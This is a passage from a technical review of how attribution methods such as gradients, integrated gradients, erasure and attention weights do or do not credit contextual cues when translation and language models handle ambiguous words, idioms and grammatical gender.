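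Whether a plain map has this weakness depends on which quantity it explains. The gradient of a word's log-probability is already a kind of contrast:

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{Ufer}}=\sum_{w}p_w\,\big(\nabla s_{\text{Ufer}}-\nabla s_w\big)$$

In the gradient of the log-probability, each competing word $w$ is weighted by its probability $p_w$. The gradient map will therefore closely resemble the contrastive one if "Bank" is the only serious competitor, but not if "Rand" (edge) and a hundred other words hold the remaining probability. Erasure, by contrast, makes a large change. Without "bank" in the source, many other German nouns become likely, so the probability of "Ufer" falls and the aligned word gets a high score. Comparing "Ufer" explicitly with "Bank" is still useful in that case.

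A contrastive map also depends on which alternative the researcher picks. If the alternative in the example were "Baum" (tree), to which "bank" might add 0 and "river" 0.5, the differences would be 4 and 1, and "bank" would have 80% again. Ambiguous words make the choice easier because the other meaning supplies the alternative. The plain map is also most misleading for these words. For an unambiguous word such as "tree", no other translation gains equally from the aligned word, so a high score for that word usually answers both questions. Of the five causes, this one gives the clearest reason to expect worse maps for ambiguous words than for others.

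### Redundant cues

In "He fished from the bank of the river", either "fished" or "river" would probably be enough to show what kind of bank it is. Consider an invented model in which $a$ is 1 if "fished" is present and 0 if not, $c$ is the same for "river", and the preference for "Ufer" is

$$f=a+c-ac$$

The function $f$ is 1 if at least one cue is present and 0 if neither is. With $a=c=1$, erasing either "river" or "fished" leaves $f$ at 1 because the other cue remains, so erasure gives both cues a score of zero. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-c$, which is also zero, and the same holds for $c$. Both methods suggest that the model ignored the context, although erasing the two cues together would remove the preference.

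Integrated gradients avoids this. On the straight line from zero to the input, both variables have the value $\alpha$, so each cue receives

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$$

The opposite case is $f=ac$, where the output requires both inputs. Here $a$ stands for "bank" and $c$ for "river". An aligned word and its cue often work this way, since without "bank" there is nothing to translate, and without "river" the model would write "Bank". Erasing either input takes $f$ from 1 to 0, so erasure gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2. Integrated gradients again gives each one half, so it produces the same map whether either input is enough, both are necessary, or each adds its own part.

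What distinguishes these cases is an interaction score, which measures how much the effect of one input depends on the presence of the other:

$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

A negative value means that the inputs can replace each other, and a positive one that they need each other.

| Function, at $a=c=1$ | Erasing one input | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
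| Either is enough: $a+c-ac$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Each adds half: $(a+c)/2$ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| Both are necessary: $ac$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |

Scoring pairs of words takes longer and produces a map that is harder to read. A sentence of ten words has 45 pairs and one of forty words has 780, and each pair requires its own run of the model. Scores for pairs can also miss larger groups. If the sentence had three cues and any one of them were enough, erasing two would change nothing, and every pair would have an interaction score of zero.

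A precaution that needs less computation is to erase words in random groups. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe a common procedure that repeatedly removes each part of the input with probability one half and records the probability of the output. The procedure then fits a linear model to predict that probability from which parts remain. In the redundant case, $f$ is always 1 when "river" is present and 1 only half the time when it is absent, so "river" gets a score of ½. It would also get ½ if both words were necessary. Erasing random groups therefore reveals the hidden cue, but not whether the cues are redundant or both necessary.

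Redundancy gives no reason to expect more failures when a translation is difficult. Single-word erasure will miss context most often in sentences with several cues, and those should, if anything, be easier to translate. The same problem affects the check on model reliance that replaces "river" with "road". In the sentence about fishing, the model may still write "Ufer" and seem not to have used "river", even if it did.

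### Averages over attention heads

The model may deal with "river" in only a few of its attention heads, and an average over all of them will then dilute the signal. Suppose, to invent some weights, that two of the 48 heads in the original Transformer's decoder put 0.6 on the cue while the other 46 put 0.01 on it:

$$\frac{2\times 0.6+46\times 0.01}{48}\approx 0.035$$

This is well below 0.10, the chance level for a ten-word sentence, even though two heads concentrate on "river". Some heads in translation models specialise in this way, for instance by linking a pronoun to its noun.

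Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose to learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2 (short for Attribution with Attention), replaces the plain average with a weighted sum:

$$a_j=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,\alpha^{(l,h)}_j$$

To find the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$, they removed random tokens from 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and recorded how the probability of the model's output changed. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted those changes. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but it is done only once, and computing the scores for a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run. If training gave the two useful heads in the example ten times the weight of the others, the weighted average for "river" would be 0.19 instead of 0.035.

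In experiments on question answering and summarisation, AT2 predicted the effect of removing tokens better than averaged attention or gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many random erasures of each text. Its advantage over averaged attention varied between models. Averaged attention was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model, so it may not fail as badly for other models.

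Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test AT2 on translation, where it may miss context. They trained it to explain whole sentences, but the choice between "Ufer" and "Bank" concerns one word. A head that matters only for ambiguous nouns might have little effect on the probability of a whole sentence and so get a small coefficient. AT2 also relies on attention weights, which apply to positions. If the vector at "bank" already contains the meaning that "river" supplied, choosing better cross-attention heads won't credit "river" with it.

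### Saturation and the choice of baseline

Plain gradients vanish where a function has become flat, or saturated. The most obvious place for this is the final probability, but there it does less damage than one might expect. In a choice between two words, the probability depends only on the difference $d$ between their scores, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_j}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial e_j}$$

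The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every input token. It falls from about 0.105 when the model gives "Ufer" a probability of 88% to about 0.001 when the probability is 99.9%. Every gradient becomes about a hundred times smaller, so if "river" had 75% of the total before, it still has 75%. With more than two candidate words, the shares can change, because the remaining probability may shift among the other candidates.

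Saturation inside the network can change each word's share of the attribution, because it can affect one token and not another. Suppose the score of "Ufer" is $b+\min(r,1)$, where $b=1$ is the signal from "bank" and $r=2$ is the signal from "river". The second term passes through a unit that has reached its ceiling, so gradient × input gives "bank" a score of 1 and "river" a score of 0. But setting $r$ to zero would lower the score of "Ufer" by 1, and integrated gradients from zero gives each word 1. The share of "river" is therefore 0% by the first method and 50% by the second. A strong cue is more likely than a weak one to push a unit to its ceiling, so gradients may miss "river" in the very cases where it determines the translation.

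Integrated gradients can also miss the cue because of the baseline it requires. If the baseline value of $r$ were 1.5 instead of 0, the ceiling would already apply at the start of the path. The score would not change along the path, so "river" would get an attribution of zero. This could happen if the baseline for "river" were the embedding of a similar word such as "lake", which also leads to "Ufer".

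Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero. Such a baseline is hard to find for a translation model when the German prefix stays in place. After "Er saß am", the model may give "Ufer" a higher probability than "Bank" even if every source embedding is zero. The scores of the source words then add up only to the difference between the output for this baseline and the output for the real source sentence. A small total may only mean that "am" was already enough to determine the choice.

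### What attributions can prove about a model

Contrast, tracing and better baselines each remove a particular source of error. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) establishes a more general limit for attribution methods that are complete and linear. It proves that, without further knowledge of the model, using these methods to infer how the model would behave if a feature changed may be no better than guessing. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

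Completeness again means that the scores add up to the whole change from the baseline. Linearity, as they define it, means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Together, the two properties tightly restrict the scores a method can give. If a function of one feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, a complete method must give that feature a score of 1, because no other feature can account for the change. But the function could be rising, flat or falling near the input, and the score would be 1 in every case, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

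The theorem extends this to models with many features. It treats the user's conclusion as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output does or does not change when one varies the signal from "river" slightly. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the dependence when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports none. Both are guarantees for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method,

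$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule is guaranteed to detect 80% of real dependences, it can be guaranteed to correctly find no dependence in only 20% of the models without one. Randomly reporting a dependence 80% of the time, without looking at the model, would do equally well.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range. An embedding compared with a zero vector normally satisfies this. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the proof would also work for discrete inputs with enough distinct values. The proof also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any of the ways in question near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give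 the right answer for linear models.

This theorem describes the worst case, and it does not show that a particular translation model is one of the bad cases. It also does not predict that attributions will favour the aligned word over the cue, since the errors can go in either direction. It concerns small changes near the input. If the contributions of the words add up, a complete and linear method gives the exact effect of resetting "river" to its baseline. Interactions between words, such as "bank" and "river", make the result inexact. The theorem does not cover averaged attention, ALTI+ or single-word erasure because they are not complete, but that is no reason to trust them more.

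To see whether ordinary training avoids the bad cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They checked whether attributions revealed which features the output was sensitive to, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method beat chance on the images. They tested no language models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to translation.

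Gradients always show whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in the input, but replacing "river" with "road" is not a small change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. A gradient at one input is not informative in this sense if we know only that the model is differentiable. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, so stronger assumptions about the model can help.

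Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They prove that enough runs will detect whether a feature matters, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, finding out whether any of ten features changes the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. For a much narrower question about one word in one sentence, one can replace "river" with a few dozen other nouns and record the probabilities of "Ufer" and "Bank" for each.

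## Do attributions reach the context of ambiguous words and idioms?

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, found that translation models put more cross-attention on ambiguous nouns themselves than on other nouns. They had expected the opposite, that the models would attend more to the surrounding words when a noun has several meanings. The result looks like direct support for the complaint about "bank" and "river", but it concerns only one method, and a later study by the same researchers explains much of it.

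### Cross-attention on ambiguous nouns

Tang and colleagues trained two German–English models on about 5.9 million sentence pairs. One was a Transformer with eight layers and eight attention heads per layer. The other was a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design that processes a sentence word by word, and it had a single attention step between encoder and decoder. They tested both on ContraWSD, a collection of about 7,200 German examples, each with an ambiguous noun such as "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a line of people. They left out sentences in which the vocabulary split the noun into pieces, leaving 6,330.

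They let the models translate these sentences, used an alignment program to find the English word for each noun, and recorded how much cross-attention the German noun received when the model wrote that word. They did the same for all nouns and for all unsplit words:

| Average weight on the aligned word | Ambiguous nouns | All nouns | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RNN** | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
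| **Transformer** | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The comparison with all nouns is fairer, because nouns attract more attention than most other words. In that comparison the RNN shows almost no difference, so the finding depends mainly on the Transformer's gap of 0.05. Because "all nouns" includes the ambiguous ones, the gap looks slightly smaller than it is. But the two groups were not matched for frequency or sentence length, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with ambiguity.

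To get the Transformer's 0.74, Tang and colleagues took the highest weight that any of the eight heads gave to the noun in each layer, and then averaged these maxima over the layers. The score is therefore not a share of the total, and a high score for the noun doesn't show that the context received little weight. For example, if one head puts 0.74 on the noun and another puts 0.10 on the noun and 0.90 on the cue, the noun scores 0.74, and the cue would score 0.90 by the same rule. The RNN has only one head, so its weights add up to 1, and 0.37 of that total fell on words other than the ambiguous noun.

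Averaging over layers also hides a pattern. The weight on the aligned word rose up to the Transformer's fifth layer and then declined, with a sharp drop for nouns in the eighth and last layer. In one example, the ambiguous word is "Stelle", which can mean a job or a place, and the cues to its meaning are "garantiert" (guaranteed) and "Leuten" (people). When the Transformer wrote "job", its last layer gave noticeable weight to both cues, but its fifth layer did not. So cross-attention can reach the context directly, but a map averaged over all layers will show little of it. The RNN also translated "Stelle" correctly, with only a little attention on "Leuten".

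After manual corrections, the RNN translated 80% of the ambiguous nouns correctly and the Transformer 86%. Accuracy was highest where the noun itself received the most attention weight. If attention to context words resolved the ambiguity, one would expect the reverse. Part of the explanation is that many nouns with a weight below 0.3 had no translation at all, so a low weight often meant that the model had skipped the word.

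Tang and colleagues concluded that the models probably determine a noun's meaning in the encoder, before cross-attention. Their experiment could not establish this because they did not mark the cue in each sentence or change it to see whether the translation changed, and a model can get many nouns right by always choosing the most common meaning. More than 80% of the errors in both models involved meanings that occurred fewer than 2,000 times in the training data.

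### Word meanings in the encoder

A year later, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) tested the explanation in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a small neural network to decide whether a possible translation of an ambiguous German noun was correct in the sentence. Its input was a vector for the noun, joined to the embedding of the translation. A noun has the same word embedding in every sentence, so a classifier that receives this embedding as the noun's vector can at best learn the most common meaning. If the encoder's vector for the noun leads to better decisions, the improvement must come from the context.

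They built about 50,800 of these items for German–English and 43,300 for German–French, again from ContraWSD. The revised version of their paper gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Vector given to the classifier | German–English RNN | German–English Transformer | German–French RNN | German–French Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word embedding** | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| **Encoder, top layer** | 94.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
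| **Decoder, top layer** | 97.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

Most of the gain over the word embedding appeared in the first encoder layer, and in the Transformers accuracy rose with each further layer. The decoder added only one to four points. An earlier study by Marvin and Koehn found no advantage for higher encoder layers, but it used only 426 examples.

The 97% may be somewhat too high. The German–English data contain about seven items per sentence, and Tang and colleagues seem to have drawn the test items at random from all of them. The classifier would then have seen most test sentences during training, paired with other translations, and could have memorized some of the answers. It could not do this from word embeddings, which are the same in every sentence. Still, memorization is unlikely to account for a gain of more than 20 points in every model. More basically, a classifier shows what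 information a vector contains, but the decoder may not use all of it.

Tang and colleagues also measured self-attention in the Transformers' encoders, this time averaged over the heads. In the first layer, almost 90% of the ambiguous nouns had their highest attention weight on themselves. This self-weight dropped steeply from the second layer on. In every layer it was lower for ambiguous nouns than for nouns in general, so more of their attention went to other words. From the second layer on, their attention also had lower entropy than that of other nouns, which Tang and colleagues interpreted as attention concentrating on a few relevant words.

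The evidence for that last step is thin, because the lower entropy could come from extra weight on the end-of-sentence marker, as it did for the slowly read words that Lim and colleagues studied. Attention may have gone to the cues for the ambiguous nouns, but Tang and colleagues measured only the weight on the noun itself and how widely the remaining weight was spread.

The two studies can be reconciled because they measured attention at different steps. In the encoder, an ambiguous noun takes in more from the other words than an ordinary noun does. The decoder then relies more on the noun's own position, because the vector there already contains the meaning. A map of cross-attention alone records only the second step, so it attributes to the noun what its context supplied, as in the invented numbers for "bank" and "river". This explanation is an inference from two sets of models. Tang and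 colleagues did not trace cross-attention back through the encoder for the same sentences, so the share that "garantiert" and "Leuten" would receive in a complete map is unknown.

### Differences between nouns and verbs

Cross-attention puts much less weight on the aligned word when the model is writing a verb, pronoun or particle than when it is writing a noun. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared the attention of German–English RNNs with 508 sentences that people had aligned by hand. On average, only 54% of the attention fell on the aligned words. Grouped by the part of speech of the English word being written, the share was 73% for numerals, 68% for nouns and 66% for adjectives, but 49% for verbs, 45% for pronouns and 36% for particles such as "off" and "up".

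Ghader and Monz wanted to know whether the departures were mistakes. They measured them with an attention loss,

$$L(y_t)=-\sum_i \text{Al}(x_i,y_t)\,\log \text{At}(x_i,y_t)$$

where $\text{At}$ is the attention on source word $x_i$ and $\text{Al}$ divides a weight of 1 equally among the words aligned with $y_t$. With a single aligned word, the loss is simply the negative logarithm of the attention on it. The average loss for verbs was almost twice that for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs more accurately. For nouns, a higher attention loss tended to go with a worse prediction. For verbs the correlation was low, so attention away from the aligned verb did little harm.

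When the model wrote a verb, some of the attention that did not fall on the aligned word went to words that plausibly matter. Adverbs (including negation) received 16% of this remainder, and auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects received 9% each. Punctuation received 14%, which is harder to explain as useful context. Ghader and Monz give no chance level for these figures. Their sentences average about 21 alignment links, so a sentence probably had around twenty words, and an equal split would give each word other than the aligned one about 5% of the remainder. If each sentence had one subject, the subject received perhaps twice its chance level.

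This makes nouns a poor place to look for context in a cross-attention map. ContraWSD contains only nouns, so that grammar alone doesn't reveal the meaning. The same test with ambiguous verbs might well show a higher context share, although the figures for verbs in general don't establish that ambiguity affects it.

### Idioms

Idioms are different because some of the words that settle the meaning of "bucket" in "kick the bucket" are inside the idiom itself. The rest of the sentence matters too, since many idioms can also be read literally. "At sea" is literal in "the sailors were at sea" but figurative in "in culinary school, I felt at sea".

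Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, studied how six-layer Marian-MT Transformers translate idioms from English into seven European languages, including Dutch and German. They used about 37,000 examples of 1,482 idioms from MAGPIE, a corpus in which people have marked phrases as figurative or literal. A program labelled a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's keywords, and otherwise as a paraphrase. Human annotators agreed with 75% to 88% of the paraphrase labels for figurative examples, depending on the language.

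The models translated idioms poorly, rendering 76% to 82% of the figurative examples word for word. Dankers and colleagues therefore focused on the figurative examples that the models did paraphrase, and compared them with literal examples translated word for word.

In the encoder, the words of a paraphrased idiom gave more attention to one another and less to nouns in the surrounding sentence. Attention from the sentence to the idiom hardly differed. In cross-attention, the source noun received less weight when the model wrote the word aligned with it. Some of that weight went to the rest of the idiom, and more went to the end-of-sentence marker. Dankers and colleagues, like Ferrando and colleagues, take this as a sign that the decoder relies less on the source and more on the words it has already written. The pattern held in all seven languages, and also when Dankers and colleagues restricted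 the data to idioms that occurred in every category or to idioms of equal length. They had to exclude up to 34% of the paraphrases from the cross-attention analysis because the alignment program found no counterpart for the noun.

This is almost the reverse of the pattern for ambiguous nouns, which attended more to their surroundings in the encoder and received more cross-attention. However, Tang and colleagues compared ambiguous nouns with nouns in general, whereas the phrases in MAGPIE are all potentially ambiguous, and the comparison is between the model's figurative and literal readings of them. Both readings might require more context than an unambiguous phrase would.

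Dankers and colleagues also ran interventions. In the first, they blocked attention to a single noun in one encoder layer and measured how much the vectors of other words changed. When the phrase was figurative and paraphrased, blocking a noun inside the idiom changed the rest of the idiom more, and blocking a noun outside it changed the idiom less. This confirms that the attention weights reflected a real difference in how much the words affect one another's vectors, though it doesn't show what happens to the translation.

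A second intervention did change the translations. They trained a series of 50 linear classifiers to predict, from the vectors of a figurative idiom's words, whether the model would paraphrase the idiom or translate it word for word. They then removed the information the classifiers had used from those vectors and ran the model again. For an average idiom, between 27% (Swedish) and 40% (Spanish) of the paraphrases turned into word-for-word translations. One Dutch translation had correctly rendered "we don't see eye to eye" as a disagreement, but afterwards it was about eyes not seeing "oog tegen oog" (eye against eye). The intervention also reduced attention within the idiom and increased attention between the idiom and its context.

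Dankers and colleagues conclude that attention and paraphrasing are causally connected, but their control experiment weakens this conclusion. When they removed information about how frequent the idiom's words were, the success rates were 27% to 34%, and for German and Swedish they were the same as in the main experiment. They took this as a sign that idiomatic translations are brittle. But if removing an apparently unrelated property has almost as much effect, the main experiment is weaker evidence about figurative meaning in particular.

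If the encoder makes less use of the surrounding sentence when it processes an idiom as a unit, as the first intervention suggests, a low attribution score for that sentence may be correct, even though the translation is difficult.

A model that uses context less may still use some of it, though. In *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021), an English–Dutch model translated idioms literally when they stood among ten random words instead of in a sentence. The model therefore does not rely on the idiom alone, and an attribution map that gives the surrounding sentence no weight would be wrong for at least some of these examples. However, a string of random words is very unusual input, so this test cannot show which words of a normal sentence the model uses.

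### Why these results do not extend to other methods

The studies that compared ambiguous nouns with other nouns, nouns with verbs, and figurative phrases with literal ones all used attention weights. Their results cannot be extended to gradient or erasure methods, which trace a translation back to the input words, whereas cross-attention stops at the encoder's output. Either kind of method might find the cues for "Stelle", or might miss them because of its own limitations, such as difficulty with redundant cues.

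The classifier results and the interventions on idioms don't rely on attention weights as explanations. They show where in the network information about meaning is available, or what changes when it is removed, but they aren't attributions because they don't divide the credit for an output word among the source words. No study seems to have computed gradients, erasure scores or ALTI+ maps for ContraWSD or MAGPIE and checked how much of the total falls on the contextual cue.

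### Work on language models since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much attribution reaches the contextual cue when a large language model translates an ambiguous word or an idiom in a sentence. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for translation in three families of models, but they separated the choice of target language from the meaning of the whole sentence and did not examine the meanings of individual words.

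Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closest in *G-IdiomAlign*. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, an idiom and asked for one with the same meaning in another language. Some prompts also included a gloss, a short English definition of the idiom. In the 189 valid answers they examined for each condition, adding the gloss raised the number of correct answers from 53 to 123 and reduced literal translations from 60 to 6.

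The attention weights showed little of this. Averaged over all heads and layers, the gloss typically received 7% of the attention in correct answers and 6% in wrong ones, while the idiom itself received 3% in both. About 90% went to the rest of the prompt, and more than half of that fell on a single token. The one-point difference for the gloss was statistically significant, but a reader could not infer from a weight of 7% that the gloss would more than double the number of correct answers. Ye and colleagues treat the weights only as correlational evidence. The prompts also presented the idioms without surrounding sentences, so the experiment tested the use of a definition in the prompt rather than ordinary context.

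Similar evidence comes from models that do not translate. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, tested 24 BERT-type models on sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They scored each model on how well the distance between its two vectors for "lamb" matched people's judgments of how related the meanings were. They also measured the strongest attention in each layer from the ambiguous word to the cue, such as "marinated". They expected more attention to go with better scores, but it went with worse ones. They suggest that good models may spread disambiguation over many attention heads, or that the strongest weight is a poor measure.

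Individual heads can still matter. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied Pythia, a family of English language models, and found a head in the smallest model that gave the cue an average weight of 0.76. Disabling it and similar heads made the model worse at separating the meanings. But the cue always stood directly before the noun. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" between the two, or made the cue a verb, the heads in the smallest model were much less reliable than some heads in a larger one. The heads may therefore be attending partly to the previous word, whatever it means, which would not help with a "river" three words away.

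Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, intervened on a model's attention to find which layers use context to interpret idioms. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small decoder-only model, sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" or "sick" would continue the figurative reading and "angry" the literal one. A preceding sentence favoured one of the two readings. They then let the idiom's words attend to the context that favoured the other reading, one layer at a time. When the original context was literal, this made literal continuations less likely, mainly in layers 2 to 6 of 16, and figurative ones more likely. When the original context was figurative, effects appeared as early as the first layer.

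These experiments test next-word prediction in English and include no translation or attribution maps. However, they show that a decoder-only model can combine an idiom with earlier context at the idiom's own position, much as an encoder does. Attention weights measured while the model writes its answer could therefore again understate the context's influence. Oh and colleagues also kept only examples in which the preceding sentence shifted the model's predictions in the right direction. An attribution method that assigned that sentence no importance in these examples would have missed context that the model was shown to use.

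## When a noun's gender depends on another word in the sentence, do attributions find that word?

In "The mechanic finished because she was tired", the English noun does not show the mechanic's gender, but the translation must. German has "Mechaniker" for a man and "Mechanikerin" for a woman, and Spanish has "mecánico" and "mecánica". Only "she" shows which form is correct, so researchers know the cue before they run the model. They can also replace "she" with "he" without changing anything else, and use the two forms of the noun as the pair for contrastive attribution. Sentences with an ambiguous word such as "bank" rarely offer all these advantages.

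Most of the studies use WinoMT, a 2019 collection of 3,888 English sentences. Each sentence mentions two professions and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because she needed a desk". In about half of the gendered sentences, the pronoun matches the profession's gender stereotype, based on US labor statistics, and in the other half it contradicts the stereotype.

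A wrong form in the translation does not prove that the model ignored the pronoun. With two people in the sentence, the model may link "she" to the wrong one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) suggests that models may treat both clauses as having the same subject, which would make "she" the carpenter. A model may also encode the cue and then override it. In speech translation, *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports wrongly gendered translations even when a classifier could identify the speaker's gender correctly from the model's internal vectors.

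### Integrated gradients for "she" and "he"

In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) computed integrated gradients for two instruction-tuned encoder–decoder models, Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and mT0-XXL (13 billion). The models translated WinoMT into Spanish and German. For each translated profession, the researchers recorded the scores of three source words: the English profession, the pronoun and, as a control, the sentence's first word, "The". They located the professions by matching the translations against a dictionary, which succeeded for 39% to 70% of the sentences, depending on the model and language.

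They averaged the scores in 16 groups, formed by model, language, gender and stereotype. In 13 of the groups, the pronoun scored higher than the English profession, so the method did not attribute everything to the aligned word. But "The" also scored higher than the profession in 14 groups, and higher than the pronoun in nine. "The" is an imperfect control because it is sometimes the article of the noun whose gender is in question. Even so, the method often ranks it above the pronoun, so it does not single out the pronoun very well.

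Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the models systematically overlook the pronoun when they get the gender wrong. Their main evidence is a comparison of correct and wrong translations, which they describe inconsistently. For female referents, the relative difference in the pronoun's score is about −14%. In the text, they take this to mean that the pronoun scored lower in the wrong translations. But according to the table's caption, a positive value means a higher score in correct translations, so −14% would mean that the pronoun scored higher in the wrong ones. The published averages don't show which interpretation is right.

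The second possibility could arise because the scores are Euclidean norms, which have no sign. If "she" makes "mecánico" much less likely and the model writes "mecánico" anyway, "she" still gets a high score. Something similar may have happened in the Dutch example from the Inseq paper, where "her" had the highest score for "zijn" (his).

The article in "La mecánica" nearly forces the noun that follows, as "am" does before "Ufer". The pronoun may therefore have had its effect on the article, in which case a low score for the noun would be correct.

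The most consistent pattern in these data is a difference between the two pronouns. Attanasio and colleagues point out that the pronoun scored higher for women than for men in six of eight comparisons, but those compare different professions, such as female nurses with male developers. Rearranging their averages so that each comparison covers the same kind of profession makes it eight out of eight:

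| Average score of the pronoun | Stereotypically male professions, "she" | Stereotypically male professions, "he" | Stereotypically female professions, "she" | Stereotypically female professions, "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flan-T5, Spanish** | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| **Flan-T5, German** | 0.254 | 0.149 | 0.266 | 0.221 |
| **mT0, Spanish** | 0.201 | 0.189 | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| **mT0, German** | 0.199 | 0.165 | 0.244 | 0.210 |

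("She" and "he" here include the other forms, such as "her" and "his".)

Part of the gap between the scores of "she" and "he" may have nothing to do with the models' use of gender cues. The same difference appears in WinoMT's 240 sentences with "they", which gives no reason to prefer either gender. When Flan-T5 chose a feminine Spanish form, the median score of "they" was 0.16, compared with 0.09 when it chose a masculine one. For mT0, the medians were 0.36 and 0.20. Feminine forms were rare (Flan-T5 produced them in only 7% of these sentences) and probably involved different professions from the masculine ones, but a pronoun's score can evidently be higher with a feminine translation even when the pronoun does not call for one.

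Attanasio and colleagues also used the scores to choose examples for the prompt. They picked four sentences in which the pronoun had scored very low and translated them correctly by hand. With these examples in the prompt, Flan-T5's accuracy in Spanish rose from 65.1% to 72.2%, while four randomly chosen examples raised it to only 68.9%. This suggests that the scores identify sentences where the model makes too little use of the pronoun.

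However, the comparison favours the selected examples. Each one mentions a second person of unknown gender, who can be translated as masculine, feminine or a random choice of the two. Attanasio and colleagues tried all three options for the selected examples and reported the best result, but they used only the random choice of gender for the baseline of randomly drawn examples. When both sets use that option, the selected examples reach 68.7% in Spanish and 64.5% in German, against 68.9% and 67.4% for the baseline. With mT0 in Spanish, the selected examples did help, reaching 60.6% against 46.6%. The evidence that low scores indicate neglected pronouns is therefore mixed.

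### Sentences without a deciding pronoun

Ordinary text often has no pronoun to indicate a person's gender, and the model picks a gender anyway. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, asked which words influence that choice. They took 60 natural English sentences that leave a person's gender open and translated them into German with OPUS-MT, an encoder–decoder model, which chose the masculine in 88.3% of them. They then wrote a second version of each translation with the opposite gender and computed contrastive attributions at the first word where the two versions differ, often the article "der" or "die". They didn't wait until the noun because the article would already have determined its gender.

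They rescaled the source scores to sum to 1 and removed the noun itself, punctuation, a few words such as "the", and the end-of-sentence marker, which was among the highest-scoring tokens. In one example, a "scotch maker" gets a new way to engage with "a consumer who might otherwise just toss that bottle away". For the gender of "consumer", the highest scores went to "scotch" (0.079), "maker" (0.075) and "engage" (0.052). The sentence has 30 words, so "scotch" had more than twice an equal share, but still less than 8% of the total.

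Nobody has established how high a score must be before a word counts as influential, so Hackenbuchner and colleagues tried four rules. They counted the top 5% to 25% of the words, only the top word, every word above a fixed score, or the smallest set of words that together reached a given share of the remaining attribution. To judge the rules, they compared the selected words with those that 20 annotators had marked as affecting their impression of the person's gender. The last rule did best, with the share set to 20%. It selected 87 words, and 83% of them had been marked by at least one annotator.

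That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The annotators disagreed a lot, and with 20 of them, their combined markings may cover a large part of each sentence. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues raised the level from 20% to 50%, which brings in many lower-scoring words, the overlap fell only to 75%. They don't report the overlap for randomly chosen words. Counting only words that at least two people had marked reduced the best overlap to 68%. They also chose the rule because it agreed best with people, so that agreement isn't independent support for it.

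Nouns made up 31% of the influential words and verbs 29%, followed by pronouns referring to other people, names and adjectives. Most were one or two links from the person's noun in the dependency tree, more often one. Human annotators most often pointed to words three links away. The model may rely on nearby words, or the attribution method may be biased towards them. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because nobody removed "scotch" to see whether "der" became less likely. Hackenbuchner and colleagues say they do not claim to give a faithful explanation.

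Rescaling could also hide how little the source sentence influenced the translation. If OPUS-MT writes "der" almost regardless of the sentence, the raw scores of all the source words may be tiny, but after rescaling they still sum to 1 and some word still scores highest. This is a serious concern because the model chose the masculine 88% of the time. The size of the scores before rescaling would help show whether the sentence had much influence.

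### Attention heads that find the pronoun

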